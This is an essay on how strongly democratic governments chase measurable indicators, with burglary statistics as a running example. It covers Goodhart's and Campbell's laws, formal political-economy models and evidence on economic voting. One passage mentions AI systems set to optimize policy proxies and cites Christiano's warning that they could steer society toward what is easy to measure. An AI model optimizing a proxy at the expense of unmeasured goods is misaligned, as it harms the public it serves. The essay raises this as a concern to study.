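# How Strongly Democratic Governments Optimize for Measurable Outcomes

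## What it means for a government to optimize an indicator

Democracies publish statistics on much of what their governments answer for, including growth, unemployment, crime, school results and hospital waiting times, and ministers, opposition parties and journalists argue over them. Critics often say that governments come to chase these figures, choosing whatever policies improve them and neglecting what they don't measure. Other observers think governments care much less about the figures than about the news, the public's current worries and the stories their rivals tell. Political scientists and economists have tested parts of both views, mostly in separate literatures.

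A government *optimizes an indicator* when it chooses policies to improve the indicator and continues even when other valued outcomes suffer. The second condition distinguishes optimizing from the ordinary use of evidence, since almost every government looks at figures and few people would want one that did not.

### Burglary as a running example

Suppose that residents want to be safe from burglars. Nobody can observe safety directly, so the government tracks how many burglaries the police record. That count is an *indicator*, a regularly published number meant to show how some public outcome is going. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* notes that people often use the term more loosely for any data on social conditions. When officials use the count in place of safety, it becomes a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome people care about. A *target*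 adds a value and a date, such as a fifth fewer recorded burglaries within three years.

Neth's philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* distinguishes proxies that cover only some of the things that matter from proxies that are merely correlated with them. Recorded burglary has both faults as a proxy for public safety. It leaves out assault and fraud, and it tracks actual burglary only to the extent that victims report it and officers record it.

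The second fault is large in practice. *Crime in England and Wales*, which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) released in October 2026, presents police records alongside a face-to-face survey of people's experiences of crime. Police recorded 10% more robberies in the year to June 2026 than in the year before, but robberies of personal property fell by 7%. The total rose mainly because police had improved how they record robberies of businesses. The ONS therefore treats recorded crime as a better guide to police activity than to crime trends, though it still prefers police data for homicide and robbery. The survey leaves out businesses and people in care homes or prisons. Its provisional response rate for the year to March 2026 was 48%, although the ONS judged that the low rate had done little to reduce the quality of its crime estimates.

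Fear of crime is another distinct outcome, because people can worry more about burglary while their risk of it falls. A government might reasonably want to reduce both the worry and the risk. Manheim (2020) points out in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that no choice of metric settles a disagreement about goals. If half the cabinet wants to reduce burglary and the other half wants to reduce fear of it, the burglary count measures progress toward only the first goal.

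*Salience* is how much attention the public and the news give a matter at a given time. A *narrative* is an account of what is going well or badly and who is responsible, and it may or may not fit the figures. In 2025 the British politician Nigel Farage held press conferences on what he called "lawless Britain". *Lawless Britain* (Nelson, 2026), a journalist's newsletter, challenged that account with crime survey figures showing that violence was down 79% from its 1995 peak and total crime without fraud was down 78%. This account of fast improvement is also a narrative, and it depends on leaving out fraud, which the survey has counted only since 2017. The Office for National Statistics put fraud at 4.5 million incidents in the latest year, up 11%, and found no statistically significant change in violence over that year. Two politicians could use accurate figures from the same release to support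 opposite narratives.

### From reporting a figure to sacrificing for it

Governments use figures with very different force. It helps to separate four strengths:

1. *Reporting.* The government publishes the burglary count and does nothing further with it.
2. *Citing.* Politicians bring the count into arguments, speeches and press releases.
3. *Deciding.* The count changes what the government does. Had it been lower, the money or the officers would have gone elsewhere.
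4. *Sacrificing.* The government keeps pushing the count down while other things that people value get worse.

A politician citing an indicator is easy to observe but proves little about whether the indicator shaped a decision. In a 2026 press release, *New figures reveal more than 9 in 10 Surrey burglaries end without a charge*, Will Forster MP reported that police in Surrey had recorded 3,045 burglaries in 2025 and that 6.4% of cases had led to a charge or summons. He used the figures to call for more neighbourhood policing and a guarantee that officers would attend every burglary. The press release would look the same whether the figures prompted these demands or someone looked for figures to support them afterwards.

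Only sacrificing amounts to optimizing in the full sense. An arithmetic example in Neth shows why the step from deciding to sacrificing matters, and why it does not always do harm. Take two goods, *x* and *y*, neither of which can fall below zero, and whose total value is *x* + *y*. Resources allow any combination for which 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 20, so each extra unit of a good takes more resources than the last. Neth's goods are happiness and beauty, but *x* could also be protection from burglary and *y* everything else the police do. The best feasible mix has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A planner who considers only *x* will push it to about 4.25, which leaves *y* at zero and makes the total 4.25 as well. The public is worse off if the police began with 3 of each, a total of 6, but slightly better off if they began with 2 of each, a total of 4, even though *y* fell to zero.

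The example rests on a theorem that Neth takes from Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. According to the theorem, when resources are limited, anyone who fully maximizes a proxy drives every good it omits down to its lowest possible level. The theorem describes only the end state and doesn't specify how quickly anyone reaches it or how low the lowest level is. In government, statutory duties, courts and protected budgets set minimum levels for the goods an indicator omits, so a department may pursue its indicator quite hard and still do limited damage.

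An agency that reaches its target can stop trying to improve the indicator. Manheim recommends this kind of limit because a standard to meet can put less pressure on a system than a quantity to maximize. A government with many targets may therefore be optimizing less than it seems, at least once it has met them.

Officials in the same government can also fall at different places on the scale, so it would be a mistake to give the whole government a single place. A minister may do no more than cite the burglary count, while a police chief whose job depends on it moves detectives off fraud cases to bring it down. Evidence about the police chief is then poor evidence about the minister.

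### Signs of strong optimization

Motives are hard to see, but strong optimization ought to leave traces.

One sign that a government optimizes an indicator is that policy follows the figure when news coverage is held fixed. Suppose the newspapers in two towns run the same number of burglary stories, but recorded burglary rises in only one town. If the police budget then grows more in that town, the figure has had an influence that coverage cannot explain. This comparison somewhat understates the figure's effect, because some ministers learn of the count through the news. A positive result also shows only that the government bases decisions on the figure, not that it would sacrifice other goals to improve it.

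*Effort bunches at thresholds.* Suppose officers have a target of reaching every burglary within sixty minutes. If many arrivals are recorded at 58 or 59 minutes and very few at 61, someone is working to meet the target. Officers may have driven faster, or they may have written down an earlier time, and the bunching alone doesn't show which. It also doesn't show that victims reached at 59 minutes were much better off than those reached at 61.

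*Unmeasured outcomes are neglected.* Economists model this as the multitask problem, in which people shift effort from their other duties to the one that is measured and rewarded. Manheim describes it in terms of weights. If a school's measured results are half reading and half arithmetic, science, art and physical education have a weight of zero. To find neglect, a researcher needs an independent measure of what the official figure leaves out, and such measures are often missing for the same reason the government did not use them.

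The last of the four is *gaming*, which means improving the reported figure without improving the outcome. An officer who logs a break-in as criminal damage lowers the burglary count without protecting anyone. But a gap between the figure and the outcome does not prove gaming. The recorded rise in British robbery, for example, came from better record-keeping and made the police look worse.

By contrast, if policy changes with media coverage while the indicator stays the same, that is evidence against optimization. Suppose ministers announce a crackdown on burglary after a run of frightening stories, but recorded burglary has been flat for a year. The count cannot explain the timing. A government can respond to both the indicator and the coverage, so the useful question is how much of its behaviour each explains, and in which kinds of decision.

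### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two writers of the 1970s gave their names to accounts of how an indicator becomes unreliable when it is used. One was the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes how the British authorities adopted a new approach in 1971, intending to steer the money supply through interest rates. They relied on a link between money, incomes and interest rates that had looked stable in past data. Within a couple of years, the link failed for the broad measure of money that the Bank of England watched most closely, but it held for a narrower measure that the Bank watched less. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Goodhart's formulation that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once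 someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

An indicator can lose its link with the outcome it measures even when nobody cheats. Suppose a government judges police by recorded burglary and opens more police stations to bring burglary down. Victims now find it easier to report, so the count rises and no longer tracks the risk of burglary as it did before. Goodhart's law is now used more broadly to mean that a measure tends to lose its link with the outcome once authorities judge people by it. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paraphrase.

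The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who was writing about social programmes, had cheating in mind. Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for social decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it become, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to track. Campbell's police example shows damage to both the indicator and the work it measures. Some American forces were under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that they solve. Officers could distort the rate by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. They could also undermine justice by offering a captured burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglar had probably not committed.

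Campbell offered this as a pessimistic law "at least for the U.S. scene" and called the evidence mostly anecdotal. He also thought that a few indicators, such as the census and the cost-of-living index, had stayed relatively uncorrupted, and he wanted researchers to find out why. Both laws describe tendencies but don't quantify them. An indicator might lose a tenth of its usefulness under pressure or nearly all of it, and only case-by-case evidence can show which.

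Goodhart's law also applies where software makes the decisions. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) shows how people who know which inputs a scoring model uses will alter those inputs, which biases the model's predictions. An *AI-optimized policy proxy* would be an indicator that a government sets an AI system to improve by choosing or adjusting public decisions. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has warned that such systems could steer society toward whatever is easy to measure. How readily elected governments would adopt such proxies depends partly on how strongly they already optimize for indicators.

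### How researchers separate causes

Most evidence on these questions is observational because researchers cannot randomly assign crime rates or newspaper headlines. Where burglary is common, recorded burglaries, news coverage and the police budget are all likely to be high, so a correlation alone cannot show why the budget is high. Researchers have a few standard ways to address this problem.

In a *natural experiment*, chance or some unrelated rule takes the place of random assignment. The British robbery figures come close to one. According to Nelson, a rule change in April 2025 made police record violent shop theft as robbery, and recorded robbery of businesses then rose by 67%. The figure rose for a reason mostly unrelated to the danger of robbery, so one could test whether ministers reacted to the figure itself. The test would be imperfect because the rule changed everywhere at once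 and well-briefed ministers knew the cause. A change that reached some police forces a year before others would allow a better test.

An *instrumental variable* is an outside influence that shifts the suspected cause and affects the result only through that cause. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether burglary stories raise police spending. A big football tournament crowds other stories out of the news. If there are 10 fewer burglary stories in tournament months and the next police budget is £20,000 lower than usual, dividing £20,000 by 10 gives an estimated effect of £2,000 per story. This estimate assumes that the tournament affects the budget only by reducing the number of burglary stories. If matches also increase police overtime, the estimate is wrong, and the error may not show in the data.

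*Regression discontinuity*, a method Campbell helped to devise, compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. If the government sent inspectors to every police force with more than 10 burglaries per 1,000 homes, forces at 9.9 and 10.1 would be nearly alike, so a sudden difference between them in later policing would probably be due to the inspectors. The method fails if forces can control which side of the cut-off they fall on. Bunching near the cut-off, which is a sign that forces are working to the target, can therefore make the comparison invalid. Even when the method works, the result applies to forces near the cut-off and may not hold for a force with 25 burglaries per 1,000 homes.

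A *meta-analysis* pools many studies of the same question into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. The main threat to its accuracy is *publication bias*, which arises because striking results get into journals more easily than dull ones. If twenty teams study an effect that does not exist, and each accepts a 5% risk of a false positive, then on average one team will find an effect. If only that team publishes, the only study in the literature will be wrong. Analysts check whether small, imprecise studies report larger effects than big ones, which is a sign of this bias, and then try to correct the average, which usually lowers it.

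## Models of why elected leaders pursue what is measured

Economists and political scientists have built several formal models of how a leader could come to optimize an indicator without caring about it. Most of them assume that leaders want to stay in office and that voters see only part of what leaders do. The models differ in which part voters see and how well voters interpret it, so some imply that better measurement would improve government and others that it would distort it.

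### Rewarding one duty out of two

The multitask model began as a theory of employment. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider a worker with several duties and an employer who cannot see effort, only noisy measures of some results. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured result. The worker puts more effort into a duty until the bonus for a little more no longer outweighs the burden. How the worker divides effort depends largely on whether the duties are *substitutes*, meaning that effort on one makes effort on the other more burdensome, as when both draw on the same working hours.

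Take a police chief whose government counts burglaries but not frauds. Let *a*₁ be effort against burglary and *a*₂ effort against fraud. The chief chooses both to maximize

*b*·*a*₁ + *m*·*a*₂ − ½(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + 2γ·*a*₁·*a*₂)

Here *b* is the reward for each unit of burglary work, and *m* is whatever makes the chief tackle fraud without a reward, such as professional pride. The last term is the personal cost of effort, and γ measures how strongly the two duties compete. At the best choice, *b* = *a*₁ + γ*a*₂ and *m* = *a*₂ + γ*a*₁, which together give

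*a*₁ = (*b* − γ*m*)/(1 − γ²) and *a*₂ = (*m* − γ*b*)/(1 − γ²)

With *m* = 1 and γ = 0.5, a rising reward for burglary work has these effects:

| Reward *b* | Burglary effort *a*₁ | Fraud effort *a*₂ | Public value if fraud work counts triple | Public value if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

As the reward rises, the chief works harder in total and triples the effort spent on burglary. Yet the public gets less total value if it values fraud work three times as much as burglary work. That total leaves out the chief's cost of effort, which also rises, from 0.67 to 2.

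A stronger burglary reward does harm here only if the public values fraud work more than 1/γ times as much as burglary work, or more than twice as much with these numbers. The last column, where both count equally, therefore shows a gain. If γ were zero, the chief would do the same amount of fraud work regardless of the burglary reward. If γ were negative, as it might be if better record-keeping helped with both crimes, rewarding burglary work would increase fraud work too.

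When fraud work counts triple, the best reward is 0.5 or lower. The chief then does one unit of fraud work, worth 3 to the public, and no burglary work. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that a fixed wage can be best even when the employer has a good measure of one duty. Their example is a builder whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose care and courtesy are not. The proof needs some strong assumptions: the job is worthless without the unmeasured duty, the builder finds time spent on either duty equally burdensome, and the builder will do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured duties to one person with strong incentives and the rest to someone else. For example, a police force could set a target for its burglary squad but not for its fraud squad.

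Data could refute the model by showing that a higher reward for one duty leaves competing, unmeasured duties intact. The 1991 paper's supporting evidence is less direct than such a test. For example, fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned outlets typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. This suggests that companies behave as if they feared distorted effort, but it doesn't show how much effort bonuses would have shifted.

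### The boom before the election

Voters cannot write a contract for their government, but they can reward it with votes. *Alternative Approaches to the Political Business Cycle* (Nordhaus 1989) restates the economist William Nordhaus's model, first published in 1975. In the model, the government cares only about winning elections. Voters dislike unemployment and inflation, and they reward the government for its record without considering what comes next. The government can push unemployment below its "natural" rate for a while, but each time it does, inflation rises and stays higher until a period of high unemployment brings it down.

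High unemployment in the first half of a term lowers inflation in both halves, so the government benefits from it twice before the election. Much of the benefit of high unemployment in the second half would arrive after the election. The government therefore accepts high unemployment early and stimulates the economy late. This cycle is stronger if voters forget the first half of the term, but it appears even if they remember the whole term equally well, as long as they ignore what happens after the election.

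Suppose that in Nordhaus's model the natural rate of unemployment is 6%, while voters would like 4% and no inflation. Suppose also that each point of unemployment below the natural rate adds 0.8 points to inflation, and that voters give squared inflation 0.4 times the weight of squared excess unemployment. Unemployment then settles into a cycle of about 6.6% in the first half of every term and 5.4% in the second, while inflation moves between about 3.8% and 4.3%. Average unemployment is still 6%. A government that planned beyond the next election could have had the same average with no swings and no inflation.

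The prediction that unemployment falls before elections and rises after them is easy to test. *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus* (Dubois, 2016) lists seven early studies that supported it and seven that didn't. Alesina and Roubini examined 18 rich economies over three decades in *Political Cycles in OECD Economies* and found that the hypothesis was "generally rejected" for output and unemployment.

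Leaders may still try to create a boom before an election but be unable to time it. According to Dubois, Milton Friedman predicted a four-year American cycle in a 1971 speech, but only if the authorities knew very precisely what monetary and fiscal policy do in the short run. Nordhaus doubted that any clear pattern would last, because voters could learn to recognize the manipulation.

An economic boom just before an election would not prove that a leader cared only about office. In a rival theory by the political scientist Douglas Hibbs, parties of the left accept more inflation to reduce unemployment and parties of the right do the reverse, so policy changes mainly when a different party takes over. But Nordhaus shows that even a purely ideological party has reason to stimulate the economy before an election, since it must win to carry out its programme.

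### Looking competent before voters can check

Many economists objected that voters in Nordhaus's model never learn. If people foresee the inflation that a boom will bring, the boom fails and the government has no reason to attempt one. More than a decade later, Kenneth Rogoff and Anne Sibert showed that an election cycle could occur even with rational voters. In their model, voters understand the government's motives but find out late how competent it is at providing public services without waste.

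Suppose an able government can provide for £95 the services that cost an average one £100. Voters see taxes and services at once, but learn about government borrowing only after the election. The able government can cut taxes by £5 and still balance its books, but an average government can make the same cut by borrowing, so voters cannot tell from a £5 cut which kind they have. To stand out, the able government has to cut taxes further than it would otherwise choose, to the point where an average government would rather lose the election than borrow enough to match it. Voters are then right to take the large tax cut as a sign of ability, and banning such cuts would deprive them of that information.

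Rogoff (1990), in *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles*, looks for the cycle in fiscal policy instead of in output and inflation, so the failure of Nordhaus's prediction about unemployment doesn't count against his theory. Economists have since tested the theory on election-year budgets, and a finding that budgets move just as much where voters see the borrowing immediately would be evidence against it. Rogoff and Sibert (1988), in *Elections and Macroeconomic Policy Cycles*, also predict that incumbents distort policy least when their private information about their own performance is extremely good or extremely bad. That is harder to test because researchers can't see this information either.

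### Visible and less visible public goods

In *Democracy, visibility and public good provision* (2007), the economists Anandi Mani and Sharun Mukand combine the two ideas. Leaders have several duties, as in the multitask model, and voters try to judge their competence. The paper starts from a puzzle about India, which after independence was very successful at preventing famine but did very poorly at preventing malnutrition. Malnutrition kills far more people, but the deaths are spread out over time and place.

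The government in the model provides two public goods. The result for each good is the sum of the government's ability, the effort it puts into that good, and random noise. Voters see the results but not the effort, and nobody, including the government, knows its ability. Sensible voters estimate ability by giving more weight to the less noisy result. An extra unit of effort on that good therefore improves the government's reputation more, so the government puts more effort there.

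Suppose that the noise has a variance of 1 for famine prevention and 4 for nutrition. Voters will then give the famine result four times the weight. If effort on each good has its own simple quadratic cost, the government will put four times as much effort into famine prevention. This ratio does not depend on how much voters value each good. If they valued nutrition three times as much as famine prevention, a planner serving their interests would put three times as much effort into nutrition, but the government would still put four times as much into famine prevention.

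Voters in this model know that the government favours the visible good and allow for it when they judge ability, so the extra effort wins no votes. The government still can't cut that effort, because voters would take the weaker result as a sign of low ability. Holmstrom and Milgrom advise weakening the incentive, which an employer can do by offering a flat wage. This does not help with elections because, as Mani and Mukand point out, the winner takes everything, so the stakes stay high.

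In this model, a good is less visible when voters can learn little about the government's competence from its results, even if those results are published. Literacy figures are easy to publish, but parents, teachers and local attitudes all affect them, so voters can't tell how much credit or blame the government deserves. The model therefore predicts that governments will neglect some published indicators. Publishing the burglary count would lead ministers to try to reduce it only if voters also believed that ministers control it.

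Mani and Mukand treat democracy as the probability that the government must face an election. A higher probability increases the government's total effort, which is the usual argument for elections. It can also widen the gap between the visible good and the less visible one, if the two compete for resources and the cost of effort does not rise too steeply. In an extension of the model, the gap narrows again in highly democratic countries.

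It would count against the theory if spending followed voters' priorities when visibility was the same, or if a clearer measure of a neglected service drew no resources towards it. Leaders who can't run again should show no bias, since the whole effect comes from the hope of re-election. The evidence in the 2007 paper is only suggestive. It includes a cross-country study in which democracies had lower immunization coverage than autocracies, but the two differ in many other ways. The paper also acknowledges that a visible good may get more money simply because a majority prefers it or a lobby pushes for it.

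### More attention, worse representation

*When salience undermines representation* (Di Lonardo and Dragu, 2025) presents a model in which policy matches voters' wishes worst on the issues they care about most. Its example is terrorism. Tougher security policy makes an attack less likely but restricts civil liberties. The leader and the voters agree on how bad an attack would be and how much liberty is worth, and the leader differs only in wanting re-election. Voters do not observe the policy, much of which is secret, but they see whether an attack happens and take one as a sign of incompetence.

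Suppose that each unit of security policy lowers the chance of an attack by ten percentage points, that *p* units cause a loss of liberty valued at ½*p*², and that avoiding an attack is worth 10 to everyone. Voters then prefer 1 unit. Suppose also that holding office is worth 10 to the leader, and that avoiding an attack raises the chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. Avoiding an attack is then worth 12 to the leader, who chooses 1.2 units. If terrorism becomes more salient, so that avoiding an attack raises the chance of re-election by 40 points, the leader chooses 1.4 units. Voters still prefer 1 unit, so the policy is now further from what they want.

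The argument also applies to other issues on which voters agree about the goal and judge leaders by results, such as crime or economic growth. It holds only if leaders bear no more of the policy's burden than voters do. A leader who found security measures personally burdensome might do too little, and greater salience could then at first bring policy closer to what voters want. The theory would be wrong if policy on such issues typically moved towards voters' preferences as the issues became more salient. Testing this requires knowing how much voters would give up for the goal, which surveys that ask only whether people want more security do not measure.

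The model also takes salience as given, but in practice politicians work hard to change it. *On the Heresthetics of Salience* (Ianni, Katsimi and Marreiros, 2026) treats voters' attention as something candidates compete over.

### Choosing the popular policy

Sometimes voters can see which policy a leader chose but not whether it worked. Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts modelled this situation in 2001. In their model, a leader has better information than voters about which of two policies will serve them, but voters start out favouring one. Voters want a competent leader, and may or may not learn before the election whether the policy was right. A leader *panders* by choosing the popular policy despite having information that it is wrong.

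In a close race, a leader who chooses the popular policy wins unless it visibly fails, while one who chooses the unpopular policy wins only if it visibly succeeds. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) quotes a description of this as an "asymmetric burden of proof". Suppose the leader is 80% sure that the unpopular policy is right. If voters have a 50% chance of learning the truth before the election, the leader has a 40% chance of winning with the unpopular policy (0.5 × 0.8) and a 60% chance with the popular one, so the leader panders. If voters' chance of learning the truth is above 62.5%, the leader is more likely to win with the unpopular policy and so does what seems right. At 75%, for example, the leader has a 60% chance of winning with the unpopular policy and a 40% chance with the popular one.

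Leaders who are far ahead or far behind have less reason to pander. A leader who is far ahead loses only after a visible failure, and one who is far behind wins only after a visible success, so both do best with the policy they expect to work. In theory, a leader can also gain by choosing a policy that is both unpopular and wrong. An unpopular policy that turns out well impresses voters, so a leader who needs to impress them may gamble on one.

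The model predicts that very popular and very unpopular leaders will make unpopular choices most often. Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics* reports that Canes-Wrone and Shotts found this pattern among American presidents. However, the causation could partly run the other way, since taking unpopular positions can make a president unpopular.

### Where the models disagree

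Suppose a government starts publishing prompt and accurate fraud statistics. The multitask model predicts that police effort will shift towards fraud if the government rewards progress against fraud, which helps the public only if fraud work is worth more than the work it displaces. Mani and Mukand's model predicts a similar shift without any formal reward, even if the public cares little about fraud, because the new figures reveal more about the government's competence. In the pandering model, leaders become more willing to choose effective but unpopular anti-fraud measures, because voters are now more likely to see those measures succeed. In Nordhaus's model, voters would gain little, because the new statistics do not correct their mistake of ignoring what happens after the election.

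The models also make different predictions about close elections. In models of pandering, leaders pander most when the race is tight. In Mani and Mukand's model, the closeness of the race makes no difference, because a given improvement in reputation always adds the same amount to the chance of winning. Rogoff and Sibert find that a more popular incumbent will not necessarily distort policy less. Data on leaders' approval ratings could therefore help distinguish these theories even when all of them predict some distortion.

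A third disagreement is about what leaders do when policies fail. Suppose voters like a crackdown on burglary, but it doesn't reduce burglary. A leader whom voters judge on results should drop it and try something harsher or more expensive that works, while one whom they judge on the policy itself should keep it as long as voters are unlikely to find out that it failed. The second leader isn't optimizing the burglary count, though they might quote it often.

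In each of these models, leaders respond to whatever voters use to judge the government, which could be an official statistic, their own experience or a run of newspaper stories. If voters judge burglary by the number of frightening stories they read, the models predict that leaders will work to reduce the number of stories, whether or not there are fewer burglaries.

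## Whether voters reward growth and jobs or the news about them

*Retrospective voting* means voting for or against incumbents according to how things went while they governed. Political scientists have studied it most closely for the economy, where governments publish figures every month or quarter and newspapers report them at once. If voters react to the economy itself, a leader who wants their votes needs real growth. If they react to the published growth rate, a flattering figure would win as many votes. If they react to coverage, a bad figure may do little harm when newspapers are mostly covering other stories.

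### How closely votes follow the economy

Kayser and Peress (2015), in *The Media, the Economy and the Vote*, compared the results of 293 elections in rich democracies with growth, unemployment and inflation. The prime minister's party won about 0.7 percentage points more of the vote for each extra point of growth, about 0.5 points less for each extra point of unemployment and 0.14 points less for each extra point of inflation. Kayser and Leininger (2015), in *Vintage errors*, quote a higher range for growth, 0.8 to 1.4 points. A government that raised growth from 2% to 3% could therefore expect to gain about one point of the vote.

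The three indicators together account for only 7.5% of the variation in these vote shares. This figure understates the economy's importance, because much of the variation is unrelated to how governments performed. For example, a governing party usually wins a larger share where it has one big rival than where it has seven.

The small effect of inflation looks odd after 2024, when incumbents in rich democracies did very badly. The New Daily (2024) reported that every incumbent government facing voters that year had lost vote share, for the first time in records going back to 1905, and quoted an economist who thought rising inflation made it very hard for governments to avoid blame. The claim isn't true worldwide, because Mexico's governing party increased its share of the presidential vote. An average over several decades could hide a reaction like the one in rich democracies. Kayser and Peress's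 sample includes Israel and Turkey, which have had bouts of extreme inflation. One percentage point more or less hardly matters at such times, so these episodes probably lower the estimated effect per point.

Some voters may also treat an indicator as a reason to choose a particular party. In *Unemployment and the Democratic Electoral Advantage*, Wright (2012) studied American county results from 175 midterm elections for governor and four presidential elections between 1994 and 2010. Higher unemployment was associated with more votes for Democrats, whichever party was in office, perhaps because voters trusted Democrats more to reduce it. If that is right, a Democratic governor has little electoral reason to reduce unemployment, even if voters follow the figure closely.

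Most voters seem to judge the country's economy as a whole. In *Economic Performance, Individual Evaluations, and the Vote*, Becher and Donnelly (2013) used 151 surveys from 18 countries and found that the economy affects the incumbent's vote largely through voters' opinions of how the national economy has been doing. The effect was stronger in countries where political power is more concentrated. This fits Mani and Mukand's model, in which a result improves a leader's reputation only if voters can trace it to the leader. Voters can't observe the national economy directly, so they must judge it from indirect evidence.

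### Whether partisanship has weakened the link

Several recent studies find that the economy now affects fewer American votes. *Partisan Polarization Mitigates Economic Voting in US Presidential Elections, 1952–2020* (Ellis and Ura, 2025) found that the vote for the president's party followed growth less closely when the two parties were further apart. Ellis and Ura calculated that conditions in 2024 favoured Donald Trump more than they would have in a less polarized country, presumably because Democrats got less credit for a growing economy.

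A series of 18 presidential elections is weak evidence that polarization in particular weakened the link between the economy and voting. American parties have been moving apart for decades, and anything else that changed over the same period could have weakened the link. Comparing states avoids part of this problem, since all states vote on the same candidates in the same year. ICPSR's *Political polarization weakens the link between the economy and voting* (2024) summarizes one such comparison by Robert Embree, who found that a state's growth had less effect on its presidential vote where politics was more polarized, and that growth had less influence on strongly partisan individuals. More polarized states could still differ from others in other relevant ways, such as which industries employ people.

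Partisans may refuse to believe that the economy is bad under their own president, or they may accept that it is bad and vote for the president anyway. Partisan bias in what people believe makes surveys hard to interpret. Aytaç, McDowell and Steinberg (2025), in *Inflation and Incumbent Support*, point out that people who already oppose a government may report higher price rises because they oppose it. A survey would then show that people who reported higher inflation were more likely to vote against the government, even if inflation had changed nobody's vote. Studies that compare votes with official figures avoid this error, but they cannot show what individual voters knew.

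Polarization has weakened economic voting but not ended it. Schaffner and Soler's *Pocketbook Voting in a Polarized Era* used American surveys from 2020 to 2024 and found that partisans mostly stayed loyal except when they were suffering most financially. Brookings' *The economy weakened support for President Trump in 2025* (2026) attributes a sharp fall in the president's approval to high prices and economic pessimism, though voters rated him better on immigration and crime. People withdraw their approval more readily than their vote, so this may overstate the effect on an election. But polarization has also made presidential elections close. Trump won the 2024 popular vote by about 1.5 points, and in a race like that a one-point effect matters a great deal to a leader.

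In *Update on effects of economy on political attitudes and behavior* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman suggests a different reason for the change. He argues that economic statistics in the news once gave voters a common baseline, which they adjusted based on their own experience. If fewer people now share that baseline, voters' opinions of the economy could drift away from the figures even if partisanship had not increased. In the United States, partisanship has increased while shared sources of news have declined, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

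### The weight of the election year

American presidential results follow growth in the election year much more closely than growth over the whole term. Kayser and Leininger put the weight of the election year at about three quarters, citing work by the economist Andrew Healy and the political scientist Gabriel Lenz. Suppose the other three years share the remaining quarter equally. A president with annual growth of 3%, 3%, 3% and then 1% leaves the economy about 10.4% larger but gets a weighted score of 1.5. Voters would much prefer a president with growth of 1%, 1%, 1% and then 4%, who scores 3.25 but leaves the economy only 7.2% larger.

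*Substituting the End for the Whole* (Healy and Lenz, 2014) reports surveys in which people said they gave all four years of a president's economic record roughly equal weight, with slightly more for recent ones. In the paper's experiments, participants saw graphs of the economy in each year of an unnamed president's term and judged how the economy had done overall. They still gave too much weight to the end. These results suggest that neither forgetting the early years nor believing the last one is the best guide to the future explains why voters give it so much weight.

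*Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth* (Lenz 2014) explains this focus as substitution. People want to know total growth over the term but don't have that number, so they unknowingly use recent growth instead. Psychologists have found the same habit in patients, who remember a colonoscopy as less painful if it ends with a spell of milder pain. When Healy and Lenz gave participants the total growth figure, they stopped giving the election year extra weight.

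The experiments removed the president's name, and with it party loyalty, the campaign and everything else competing for a voter's attention. They show that people can use a total when given one, but not whether voters would notice or believe one published by a statistical office. There is also some disagreement about how short-sighted voters are. Kayser and Leininger cite work by Christopher Wlezien in which the last two years of a term count more evenly.

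Even so, the experiments change how we should interpret Nordhaus's model, in which voters reward a boom shortly before the election. Voters may do this partly because of which figures are published. YouGov's *Why The Recent Economy Matters* (2012) notes that government agencies and the media rarely report how much incomes have grown over a term. If they reported this prominently, an election-year boom might win fewer votes, and leaders would have more reason to care about growth in their first three years. They would still be pursuing an indicator, but one closer to what voters say they want.

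### First estimates and later revisions

Kayser and Leininger distinguished the economy's actual performance from the figures voters heard at the time. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes a first estimate of each quarter's growth one or two months after the quarter ends, then revises it repeatedly, sometimes for decades. The revised figure is usually more accurate, but newspapers mostly cover the first estimate. Voters are probably learning from their own jobs and wages if votes follow the revised figures more closely, and from the news if votes follow the first estimates more closely.

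First estimates of growth can differ greatly from later ones. In 1992, when President George H. W. Bush ran for re-election, the Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated second-quarter growth at 0.8%, but by 2014 it had raised the figure to 4.3%. Across the elections since 1984, the first estimate of second-quarter growth differed from the estimate as of 2012 by an average of 1.5 percentage points.

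Kayser and Leininger took three established models for forecasting presidential elections, each of which combines growth with the president's approval rating or an opinion poll. They added their own model, the "End-Heuristic", which gives each quarter twice the weight of the one before it. They forecast the eight elections from 1984 to 2012, using only earlier elections to fit each model. The table shows the forecasts' average error, in percentage points, for the incumbent party's share of the two-party vote.

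| Model | First estimates | Figures as revised by 2012 | Forecasters' usual practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis-Beck and Tien | 1.78 | 2.27 | 1.79 |
| Abramowitz | 2.27 | 2.54 | 2.24 |
| Campbell | 2.46 | 2.96 | 2.48 |
| End-Heuristic | 1.67 | 2.01 | 1.58 |

First estimates gave better forecasts than the 2012 figures in all four models, by 0.27 to 0.50 points. The errors also tended to grow as revisions accumulated. In the Lewis-Beck and Tien model, using figures published ten years after an election added about 0.4 points to the average error. In practice, forecasters do about as well as they would with first estimates alone, because they use revised figures for past elections but have only the first estimate for the coming one.

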